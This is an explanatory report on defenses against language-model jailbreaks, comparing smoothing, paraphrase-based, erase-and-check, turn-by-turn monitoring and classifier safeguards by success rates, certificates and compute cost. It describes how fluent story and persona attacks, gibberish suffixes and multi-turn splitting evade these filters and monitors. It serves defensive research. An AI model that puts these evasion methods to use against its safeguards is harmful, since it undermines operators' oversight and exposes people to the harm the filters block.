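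An operator can make the random choices depend on the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same draws. But the attacker can get new draws by changing one harmless character, so the operator would also have to limit how many similar prompts a user can send.

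## Semantic attacks and smoothing by paraphrase

Many of the prompts that beat the twelve defenses read like ordinary prose. Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak prompt semantic when its perplexity is in the range of normal text and the attack doesn't depend on any short span, so deleting a few tokens can't stop it. Typical examples put the request inside a story, give the model a persona with unusual permissions, or present the harmful act as a hypothetical. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were initially designed to counter GCG suffixes, which meet neither condition.

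### Why typos leave a fluent attack working

A GCG suffix fails when random changes hit the wrong characters. For the average attacked Llama 2 prompt at q = 5%, fewer than one copy in a thousand leaves all 96 suffix characters unchanged. A story-based attack survives the same changes because the model can still follow the plot and the request inside it. About 77% of the story's five-letter words stay intact, and most of the others have one wrong letter.

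An operator can raise q until the story becomes unreadable. At q = 20%, only about a third of five-letter words stay intact. But the changes don't depend on what the text is about, so a harmless question loses words at the same rate. It probably loses more of its meaning, because a persuasive prompt tends to be longer and to state its premise more than once.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna. With 10% of characters swapped, SmoothLLM cut the model's score on following ordinary instructions from 46.8% to 18.7%, and 46% of the PAIR prompts still got through. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* similarly found that changing whole words worked better than changing characters against PAIR, while changing characters worked better against GCG.

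### SmoothLLM against PAIR

PAIR's attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a judge's score, and revises the prompt until the judge scores an answer as a jailbreak or the queries run out. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against PAIR on JailbreakBench, with ten copies of each prompt and q = 5%. The target models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current models.

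| PAIR's success rate | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

Another defense in the same test, deleting every word that wasn't in a dictionary, changed none of the rates, so PAIR's prompts evidently don't depend on gibberish. SmoothLLM cut the success rate by roughly half on Vicuna and GPT-4, where the perplexity filter did little. On GPT-3.5 the filter did almost as well as SmoothLLM, which is odd because PAIR's prompts are fluent, and Robey and colleagues don't explain it. They report a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5 in the main text, but their table shows a factor of about six.

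Other groups have repeated the comparison, including Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), whose revised paper has the same title as the 2024 one and uses 150 harmful requests instead of 50.

| Test of SmoothLLM against PAIR | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 82% → 47% | 76% → 12% |
| Ji and colleagues, 2024 | 100% → 46% | 92% → 60% |
| Ji and colleagues, 2025 | 93.7% → 50.0% | 76.0% → 33.7% |
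| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* | 98% → 52% | 56% → 34% |

In all four tests, about half the attacks on Vicuna survive the defense. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate under the defense ranges from 12% to 60%. The perturbation rate can't explain this gap, because Ji and colleagues (2024) changed twice as many characters as Robey and colleagues, which should have stopped more attacks. The gap may come from the judges, since Robey and colleagues used the standard JailbreakBench judge, while Ji and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the answers. The groups also generated their own PAIR prompts, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times under the same name.

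### Erase-and-check without its theorem

Theorem 1 doesn't cover PAIR, which rewrites the request, so whatever erase-and-check catches depends on how well its filter spots harm in fluent text.

In the 2024 test by Ji and colleagues, erase-and-check let through 10% of PAIR prompts and 2% of AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna, fewer than any other defense. They used Vicuna itself as the filter, with 20 shortened versions per prompt. Vicuna's instruction-following score fell to 22.9%, so the filter was also rejecting many ordinary requests. Pratap and colleagues found that their semantic prompts had exactly the same success rate at every erase length they tried, as expected if shortening the prompt never exposes anything the filter had missed.

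### Rewriting the prompt instead of damaging it

Ji and colleagues, who include Robey and the other designers of SmoothLLM, proposed SemanticSmooth to solve the typo problem. It keeps the copies, the judge and the vote but replaces random typos with rewrites that are meant to preserve the meaning. There are seven kinds:

- correcting the spelling and grammar;
- putting the verbs into the past tense;
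- replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms;
- translating the prompt into French;
- summarizing it;
- paraphrasing it;
- reformatting it as Markdown, a simple markup language for headings and lists.

The protected model itself rewrites the prompt, following an instruction. Because it samples its words, the same operation can produce a different text each time. The defense then takes a vote over ten rewritten copies.

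Different prompts call for different operations. Correcting the spelling turns much of a GCG suffix into ordinary words, which changes the tokens the attack depends on, but it barely changes a PAIR prompt, which has few errors to correct. Summarizing can remove a fictional frame, though not always completely, and it can also drop details that a harmless request needs. In Ji and colleagues' example, the summary of a PAIR prompt is shorter but keeps the story and the demand that the answer open with agreement.

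SemanticSmooth therefore chooses operations separately for each prompt. A pre-trained sentence encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a single trained layer turns those into a probability for each of the seven operations. Let πθ(x) be these probabilities for prompt x, F the protected model and T the operation drawn. Training chooses the layer's weights θ to maximize

E[ −J(F(T(x′))) ] + E[ C(F(T(x))) ],

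where x′ is an attacked prompt and x a harmless one. J is 1 if the model answers and −1 if it refuses, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term rewards refusing attacks and the second rewards answering ordinary requests well. Each training step scores a single rewritten copy, which is cheaper than running the whole vote.

The trained layer mostly picks summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. In effect, it is a small attack detector that determines how much to change each prompt. If it misclassifies an attack as harmless, the attack gets only a minor edit, such as a spelling correction.

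### What the rewrites stop and what they cost

These are the 2024 results for Vicuna, with 50 AdvBench requests per attack. AutoDAN refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last two columns measure ordinary performance by the share of precise instructions the model follows and by its AlpacaEval score.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
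| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Spelling correction only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Operations drawn at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Operations chosen by the trained layer | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

Spelling correction barely lowers the instruction-following score but lets half the fluent attacks through. Summarizing stops more of them but lowers the score by more than a third. The trained layer combines the stronger defense of summarizing with the small score loss of spelling correction, as a working detector should. Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 instructions from the same benchmark that supplies the fourth column, so the AutoDAN and AlpacaEval columns are the fairer test. It did well on both.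 However, each request counts for two percentage points, and the 20% for PAIR is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 33%.

The loss in instruction-following varies by model. With the trained layer, GPT-3.5's score fell only from 60.8% to 58.7%, but Llama 2's fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. The model answers a paraphrase of the user's request, which can lose details such as a required format, and Llama 2 may be worse at preserving them when it rewrites.

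The undefended row also needs careful reading. PAIR succeeded on 86% of requests to undefended Llama 2 in this test, but on 16% in the same paper's adaptive test, and Robey and colleagues measured 4%. The most likely explanation is that the first test mostly used prompts already known to have worked. When the attacks were run directly against the defended Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 34% and AutoDAN's was 42%.

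In the 2025 version, Ji and colleagues dropped AutoDAN from the main table and added a random-search attack and two sets of handwritten jailbreaks, including the "Do Anything Now" family, which gives the model a persona without rules. On Vicuna, the trained layer cut the success rate of those persona prompts from 42.7% to 10.0%, compared with 19.3% under SmoothLLM with swaps. Random search still succeeded 28.7% of the time.

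The new question-answering scores disagree with earlier ones. SmoothLLM with swaps scored 25.6% on PIQA, while Robey and colleagues had measured 66.1% at q = 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower score suggests that the test counted refusals and garbled replies as wrong answers. There would have been more of both if the test kept the 2024 setting of q = 10%. SemanticSmooth scored 67.4%, within a point of undefended Vicuna.

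### Gibberish that carries a meaning

Unexpectedly, when Vicuna paraphrased a GCG prompt with a gibberish suffix, the paraphrase often contained a fluent instruction, such as a demand for a cheerful tone. Ji and colleagues showed people one answer from the model and paraphrases of two prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes. People correctly identified which prompt had produced the answer 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

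Ji and colleagues also sorted 100 such paraphrases by hand. In 25 the suffix became a request for an unusual output format, in 23 a request to answer in code, in 17 a change of tone, in 10 a role-play and in 8 a change of language. The remaining 17 lost the suffix. Some GCG suffixes thus seem to work as compressed versions of the tricks people write by hand. A rewrite can keep the trick while changing the exact tokens, which may be why 12% of GCG attacks survived paraphrasing on Vicuna and 22% survived the change of tense.

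### Can a vote over paraphrases carry a certificate?

Ji and colleagues claim no certificate for SemanticSmooth, and the mathematics of smoothing shows what one would need. Let T(y | x) be the chance that the rewriter turns prompt x into text y, and h(y) the chance that the model refuses y. The share of refusals among the copies of x is

p(x) = Σ_y T(y | x) · h(y).

If an attacker sends x′ instead, this share can fall by at most

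D(x, x′) = ½ · Σ_y | T(y | x) − T(y | x′) |,

which measures how little the two sets of rewrites overlap. Suppose that each prompt has ten equally likely rewrites and that the two prompts share eight of them. Then D is 0.2, and a prompt whose copies draw 90% refusals keeps at least 70%. If they share none, D is 1 and the vote on x gives no information about x′.

Masking gives a certificate because a counting argument bounds D for every attack that replaces r tokens. Nobody has such a bound for a language model's rewrites. An operator with an open model could estimate D for one pair of prompts, but a certificate has to cover every prompt the attacker might send, and a proof can't work through all prompts with the same meaning.

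The overlap is also likely to be small, because a rewrite is a long series of word choices. Suppose the rewriter's choices for the two prompts overlap by 95% at each of 20 words. The complete rewrites are then guaranteed to overlap by only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a majority vote needs more than half. Ji and colleagues sample only from the most likely words that together make up half the probability, which narrows each set of rewrites further.

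A perfect rewriter would produce the same set of rewrites for every version of a request, so D would be zero. But a model that could do that would already recognize the request however it was worded, so a safety filter built on it would make the vote unnecessary.

A smoothing method can include paraphrasing and keep its certificate if it applies simpler noise first. Ji, Hou and colleagues, in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, mask random words and then have the model fill the gaps. The filling step uses only the masked copy, so the proof can treat it as part of the classifier, and the masking bound applies unchanged. The certified radius is still measured in replaced words, so a reworded request falls outside it. Pratap and colleagues note that the method's certificates concern sentiment and news labels, and that its evidence on jailbreaks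 is purely experimental. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave extending their SmoothLLM bound to semantic changes for future work.

An operator can still measure how often the model refuses paraphrases of one prompt, but the result says nothing about the next prompt.

### Tests on newer models

Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether paraphrasing helps. The paper introducing DR-Smoothing, a rival method, tested SemanticSmooth with the trained layer against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Pratap and colleagues tested semantic smoothing on the same hundred prompts and six open models (14 to 35 billion parameters) that they used to test erase-and-check. The prompts came from more than 40 public sources and were not written with any defense in mind.

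| Test | Model | Attack | No defense | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* | Qwen2.5 7B | PAIR | 32% | 14% |
| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* | Qwen2.5 7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 46% |
| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense* | GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 64% | 38% |
| Pratap and colleagues | Phi-4 | Public prompts | 24% | 32% |
| Pratap and colleagues | Granite | Public prompts | 56% | 62.5% |

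Across the six models, semantic smoothing raised the average success rate from 13.33% to 16.00%. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies, because neither set gives a neutral measure of the defense. Ji and colleagues' attacks started at or near 100%, so even a useless change to the prompt could only lower the rate. Most of Pratap and colleagues' prompts had already failed against the undefended models, so smoothing could prevent few successes but could turn many refusals into successes.

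Rewriting a request can also make a model less likely to refuse it by making it sound milder. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) gives some evidence of this in a study of attacks that encode a harmful request, for instance as a programming task, on models that read both images and text. With a summaries-only version of SemanticSmooth, the models refused 24% of harmless requests, down from 26% without it, because the summaries softened borderline wording. The same softening could make the models more likely to answer a harmful request.

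The encoded attacks in that test still had a combined success rate of 81%. Using ten copies instead of five gave 83%, a difference that chance easily explains. Nearly all of the defense's benefit came from stopping the one attack that hides requests in code.

In Pratap and colleagues' test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. Without a defense, the attack success rates for Phi-4 and Granite add up to 80%, and dividing that by the six models tested gives the reported average of 13.33%. The other four models must therefore have resisted practically every prompt, even undefended. Pratap and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but only for attacks of the same type, since a model that resists single prompts may still fail in a long conversation.

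### Persuasion and conversations

Persuasive prompts are hard to defend against by paraphrasing because the persuasion is part of the meaning. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compares persuasion styles on open models in several Indian languages. Appeals to authority, misrepresentation and logical arguments worked much better than appeals to what the listener supposedly believes. A faithful paraphrase keeps a false claim of authority or a chain of reasoning. A paraphrase that drops them will also drop the reasons honest users give for their requests.

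Models were easier to persuade in English and Hindi, which they handle well. Attacks succeeded less in some other languages, often because the models knew those languages poorly rather than because they were safer. SemanticSmooth's translation step can likewise stop an attack because the model no longer understands the prompt. Ji and colleagues chose French because all their models handle it well, but translation still cut Vicuna's instruction-following score from 46.8% to 30.1%.

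An attacker can spread persuasion over many messages in a conversation. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite earlier work in which psychological manipulation over several turns raised success rates by up to 32 percentage points. *PsychJail* (2026) automates this with reinforcement learning. Its attacker learns to choose the next persuasion tactic based on the target's last reply, whereas earlier persuasion attacks mostly relied on fixed templates. Ji and colleagues' tests of SemanticSmooth and the tests in the DR-Smoothing paper used single prompts, so they don't show how a vote would hold up against such an attacker. If the operator paraphrases only the latest message, the model still reads the earlier messages unchanged.

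Pratap and colleagues tested a defense designed for conversations, a monitor that adds up evidence of harm turn by turn. Each turn gets a score ℓ, positive if it looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary chat and negative otherwise. The running total after turn i is

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

and the monitor stops the conversation once G reaches a set threshold. This rule has a guarantee of its own: among rules with the same rate of false alarms, it is close to the fastest at detecting an attack in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the scores are positive on average once the attack begins. An attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking questions keeps them negative, so the total stays near zero. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.11% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak.

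## The cost of many passes and the record of deployment

Defenses that run a model many times on each prompt increase the operator's computation and can make the user wait longer. With SmoothLLM, for example, computation can grow tenfold while the wait grows by less than a fifth.

### Ten answers in about four seconds

SmoothLLM with ten copies generates ten answers and judges each one. Robey and colleagues timed it with different numbers of copies, running Vicuna on an A100 and Llama 2 on an A6000, a slower GPU. These are their times for swap perturbations, averaged over five trials.

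| Copies | Vicuna, seconds per prompt | Llama 2, seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.66 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.56 |
| 6 | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| 8 | 3.93 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 4.36 |

Ten copies took 15% longer than two for Vicuna and 32% longer for Llama 2. The table doesn't list a time for one copy, but extending the trend gives about 3.6 seconds for Vicuna, which would make ten copies about 17% slower than one.

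Batching explains nearly all of this. If the model had written the answers one after another, ten copies would have taken five times as long as two, or about 18 seconds. The code that Robey and colleagues published processes up to 64 copies at once, so ten copies fit in one batch. To write one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 26 gigabytes for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna in this test. It reads them once per step whether the batch holds one copy or ten, and the additional arithmetic takes little time while the batch is small. The batch also runs until its longest answer finishes, so more copies make a long wait slightly more likely.

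SmoothLLM's published times come from a test that ran one prompt at a time and left most of the GPU's capacity unused, so they don't measure its speed on a fully loaded server. A busy service fills its batches with other users' prompts, so nine extra copies of one prompt displace nine others. The operator then needs close to ten times the hardware to serve the same traffic.

The texts were also short, as the attacked prompts averaged under 200 characters and the code limits answers to 100 tokens by default, or about 75 words. The model needs separate working memory for each copy's prompt and answer, about 0.8 megabytes per token for a model of Vicuna's size and design. Ten copies of a 10,000-token prompt would need about 80 gigabytes, which is all the memory on the larger version of the A100, before counting the model's weights. The copies can share little of this memory because each has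 different random changes. Only the developer's instructions are the same in every copy, and CSS, the masking defense for chat models, saves some work by processing them once.

The judge in the published code is a phrase list, which takes almost no time to run. A better judge takes more compute. Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard or GPT-4 to score other attacks, and using such a model for the vote would add ten judge calls to every prompt.

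*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, which introduced CSS, has the only comparison here that times several defenses on a single, more recent model, Llama 3 8B.

| Defense | Seconds per prompt | Relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| CSS, 70% of tokens kept | 1.95 | 2.3 |
| SmoothLLM | 2.10 | 2.5 |
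| SelfDenoise | 3.45 | 4.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 4.20 | 4.9 |

SmoothLLM looks much slower here than in the original test, where ten copies added perhaps 17%. The comparison doesn't give the number of copies, the batch size or the length of the answers, any of which could explain the difference. Its figures also conflict with a second table in the same paper, which lists CSS at 98 milliseconds for the same setting, a twentieth of the 1.95 seconds above. Neither time can include the 100,000 copies behind the CSS certificates, because even 1.95 seconds would require a GPU cluster to process more than 50,000 copies a second. The comparison does support a rough ordering, in which a perplexity filter adds almost no delay and every defense with repeated passes at least doubles the wait.

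### The wait before the first word

Chatbots usually show an answer as the model writes it. SmoothLLM can't, because it picks its answer only after the judge has labeled all the candidates. At about 36 milliseconds per token, the speed in the Vicuna test, a user would wait 36 seconds to see any of a 1,000-token answer. An undefended model would take just as long to finish but would show its first words in a fraction of a second.

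The problem is worse for models that reason at length before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, ten copies produce 55,000 tokens, and the user sees none of the answer until the slowest copy has finished.

An operator could shorten the wait by voting on the start of each answer. RESTA, which adds noise to embeddings, votes only on the first 20 tokens and then lets the model continue normally. SmoothLLM could similarly cut off each copy's answer after 20 tokens, check for refusals, and answer the original prompt if the vote allows it. With ten copies and a 500-token answer, the model would write 200 tokens for the vote and 500 for the user, or 1.4 times the undefended amount instead of ten times. The vote would delay the first word by about 0.7 seconds.

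This shortcut would miss any refusal that comes after a compliant opening. It also passes the original prompt to the model, including any adversarial suffix, so the defense depends entirely on the vote detecting the attack.

Erase-and-check doesn't have this problem, because the filter checks only the prompt. It can delay the first word, but the rest of the answer can appear as usual.

### Erase-and-check: from a third of a second to days

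Erase-and-check's running time depends mostly on where the attacker may have put the added tokens. Kumar and colleagues measured it on safe prompts with the DistilBERT filter, using one A100 GPU.

| Threat model | Most tokens erased | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 0.28 |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 4.59 |
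| Scattered tokens | 6 | 28.11 |

A delay of a third of a second is tolerable, but 28 seconds is too long, and a six-token attack is still short. For inserted blocks, the Llama 2 filter was up to 40 times slower than DistilBERT, which would mean about 11 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation.

Because the test prompts were so short, even 30-token blocks required only about 106 checks, which works out at about 3 milliseconds per check.

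For a 100,000-token prompt, such as a long contract or a large code file, the number of checks for one block of up to 20 tokens is

1 + Σⱼ (100,000 − j + 1) = 1,999,811, for j = 1 to 20.

At 3 milliseconds each, two million checks would take 100 minutes, but each check would have to read a text about 7,000 times longer than in the test. The filter would process about 200 billion tokens, which would take more than two days even at a million tokens per second. DistilBERT also can't read more than 512 tokens at a time, so the operator would need a different filter.

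Suffix mode would still need only 21 checks. But at this length, both guarantees cover only a harmful text of nearly 100,000 tokens, not a short harmful request inside a long document.

The three uncertified shortcuts are fast. On attacked prompts with the DistilBERT filter, RandEC took less than 0.03 seconds, GreedyEC less than 0.06 and GradEC less than 0.4. GreedyEC's time is surprisingly short given that each round checks about 35 versions of an attacked prompt. Even if it stopped after three rounds on average, it would make about 100 checks in less than 0.06 seconds, several times faster than the 3 milliseconds per check above. The exhaustive procedure could therefore probably run faster than its published times if the checks were grouped into larger batches. That would help with short prompts but would hardly matter for two million checks on a long one.

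### Does the attacker or the defender pay more?

The GCG attack uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 to answer one prompt. Robey and colleagues conclude that the defense is five to six orders of magnitude more efficient.

In one experiment, researchers ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, saved the suffix after every 50 steps, and tested each saved version against SmoothLLM with two to twelve copies of the prompt. The attack grew stronger with more steps, but adding a few copies canceled the gain.

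The ratio is smaller than they state. With ten copies it is 256,000 to 10, or 25,600, which is between four and five orders of magnitude, and with twenty copies it is 12,800. It exceeds 100,000 only with two copies.

The queries also differ in size, since a GCG query only calculates the probability of a fixed opening, while a SmoothLLM query generates an answer. Time is therefore a fairer measure than the number of queries. GCG takes 90 minutes per suffix, about 1,300 times the 4.2 seconds that SmoothLLM takes with ten copies on the same GPU, though Robey and colleagues describe the gap as several thousand times.

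A ratio of 1,300 would still favor the defender if every attacked prompt needed a new suffix and no one else used the chatbot. But an attacker can reuse a suffix that works on many requests, so it only has to find that suffix once. The defender can't tell in advance which prompts are attacks, so it has to run the extra passes on every prompt, including harmless ones.

For a million prompts with ten copies each, the model writes ten million answers, nine million more than without the defense. The defender's extra queries exceed those needed to find one GCG suffix after about 28,000 prompts. Judging by the Vicuna figures, nine extra copies add about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per prompt, so the extra time exceeds the 90 minutes needed for the suffix after roughly 9,000 prompts. A million prompts would take about 170 extra GPU-hours, and possibly more on a server with no spare capacity.

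The comparison is even less favorable to the defender when an attack needs few queries. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries," which Robey co-wrote, introduced the PAIR attack. Against SmoothLLM with ten copies, those twenty queries make the defender generate 200 answers.

The defense may still be worthwhile, because preventing serious harm from a jailbreak could justify a lot of computation. The ratio of queries is the wrong way to decide, because the operator's bill grows with all traffic, while the attacker's depends on how many new suffixes they need.

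An operator could reduce computation by smoothing only the prompts that a fast first filter finds suspicious. If the filter selected 2% of prompts and the model answered ten copies of each, the average would be 1.18 answers per prompt. But an attack that got past the filter would never reach the vote, so any certificate would hold only for attacks that the filter is proven to catch.

### What the public record shows

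Code for smoothing defenses is easy to find. Robey and colleagues published theirs under the MIT license, which permits commercial use, and their page links to one outside reimplementation. Their own release is research code that loads one of two models from 2023 and runs stored attacks against it. Its main script prints a variable that it never defines, so it would stop with an error before saving any results.

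*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* (Floyed, 2024) implements smoothing for panda-guard, an open toolkit for testing jailbreak attacks and defenses. By default it makes three copies, swaps 10% of the characters and processes the copies as a batch. Three copies take less compute than ten but make the vote less reliable. If each copy has a 30% chance of being jailbroken, the attack wins the vote 22% of the time with three copies and about 5% with ten. The code also alters only the user's latest message, so an attack spread over several turns stays largely intact.

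The toolkit also has a semantic smoothing defense. According to panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*, it makes three samples by default, with a batch size of one, and uses a separate language model to rewrite the prompt. Each prompt therefore needs three rewrites and three answers, and the waiting times probably add up because the batch size is one.

Researchers can run the methods in a toolkit and compare them with others, but a method's being there isn't evidence that anyone uses it to protect a public chatbot. As of October 2026, no developer of a major chatbot appears to have announced using SmoothLLM, erase-and-check or any later certified defense on its users' prompts.

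The safeguards that developers do describe use other models to check conversations, rather than taking a vote over altered copies of a prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic used classifiers of this kind to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes two levels of monitoring for biological risks. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and a reasoning model examines those that do.

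The lack of public reports doesn't prove that nobody uses smoothing. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defenses, because attackers would read them. A company might also use altered copies of prompts on a small share of suspicious traffic without mentioning it.

The major chatbots show their answers word by word, almost immediately. They couldn't do this if they first had to vote over complete answers, as in the original form of SmoothLLM. This suggests that they don't use such a vote for ordinary conversations, but they could still use methods that check only the prompt, such as erase-and-check, or votes on a few opening tokens.

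### What developers pay for classifiers

Anthropic's published figures for its classifiers give a rough idea of the added computation and refusals a developer can expect. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and required too much computation to be practical. The improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

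The successor, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses much less computation. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. Part of the screening uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal representations. The model computes these representations anyway while writing its answer, so the probes add very little work. Anthropic reports that the system uses about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that reads the whole exchange, adds about 1% to total computation and refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

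The table below converts these overheads into extra answers per million prompts. Each rewrite counts as one answer, although rewrites are often shorter.

| Defense | Extra work, in answers per million prompts |
|---|---|
| Semantic smoothing, ten copies | 19 million |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 9 million |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 2 million |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 237,000 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | about 10,000 |

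Even with three copies, SmoothLLM adds more than eight times as much computation as the first Anthropic system and about 200 times as much as the second. Anthropic measured its own systems, and the refusal rates come from its own traffic, so those rates aren't directly comparable with the 4% of ordinary queries SmoothLLM rejected in the *SecurityLingua* test. The difference in computation is so large that it would remain even if any of these figures were considerably wrong.

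The classifiers have no certificate. Anthropic's evidence for them comes from long periods of testing by people who try to break them, and this kind of evidence has often proved unreliable for other defenses. In a public challenge in February 2025, a few participants got past the first system on every question. An operator who chooses classifiers gives up a proof in return for less computation and broader coverage.

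### Which explanation fits best?

No developer appears to have published its reasons for not using smoothing, so any explanation must be inferred from the method's computing requirements and test results. The four main possible reasons are the computation it requires, the damage it does to ordinary answers, its weakness against fluent attacks, and the availability of filters that need less computation.

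The added computation is a strong explanation for the apparent lack of deployment of SmoothLLM and its semantic versions. Developers seem willing to accept some overhead for safety. Anthropic described a system that added nearly a quarter to computation, but then worked to reduce that overhead to about 1%. Generating nine extra answers per prompt adds far more than either figure, and a certificate computed from measured votes would usually need hundreds or thousands of copies of the prompt.

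Nobody seems to use erase-and-check against adversarial suffixes, probably because of its false alarms and narrow certificate. Computation can't explain it. With a small filter like DistilBERT (about 66 million parameters), checking a short prompt 21 times takes far less computation than generating one answer with a model that has billions of parameters.

The quality loss would matter even if the extra passes required no computation. In one test, random typos cut Vicuna's instruction-following score by more than half, and few operators would accept such a loss for all users to stop a small number of attacks. Paraphrasing reduces the damage but adds more computation.

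Weakness against fluent attacks probably contributes to smoothing's limited deployment, but it can't be the whole explanation. Companies still sell and use filters, even though Nasr and colleagues got past several commercial and open ones more than 70% of the time. A weak safeguard can be worth having if it takes little compute and does little harm to ordinary use, but smoothing with full answers takes a lot of compute and makes ordinary answers worse.

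The best-supported explanation is that filters needing less computation are available, though the support is mainly for attacks that don't consist of gibberish. A trained classifier reads the prompt once, can learn to recognize rewritten requests and lets the chatbot show its answer immediately. For gibberish suffixes, the evidence about the simplest alternative, a perplexity filter, is mixed. In Robey and colleagues' test, it stopped GCG about as well as SmoothLLM did. In the comparison on Llama 3, it let through 45.3% of GCG attacks, against 3.5% for SmoothLLM. The second test's filter was stricter, set to reject the most unusual 5% of harmless text, so it should have caught more attacks. The gap must therefore come from something else, such as the suffixes or the model that measured perplexity.
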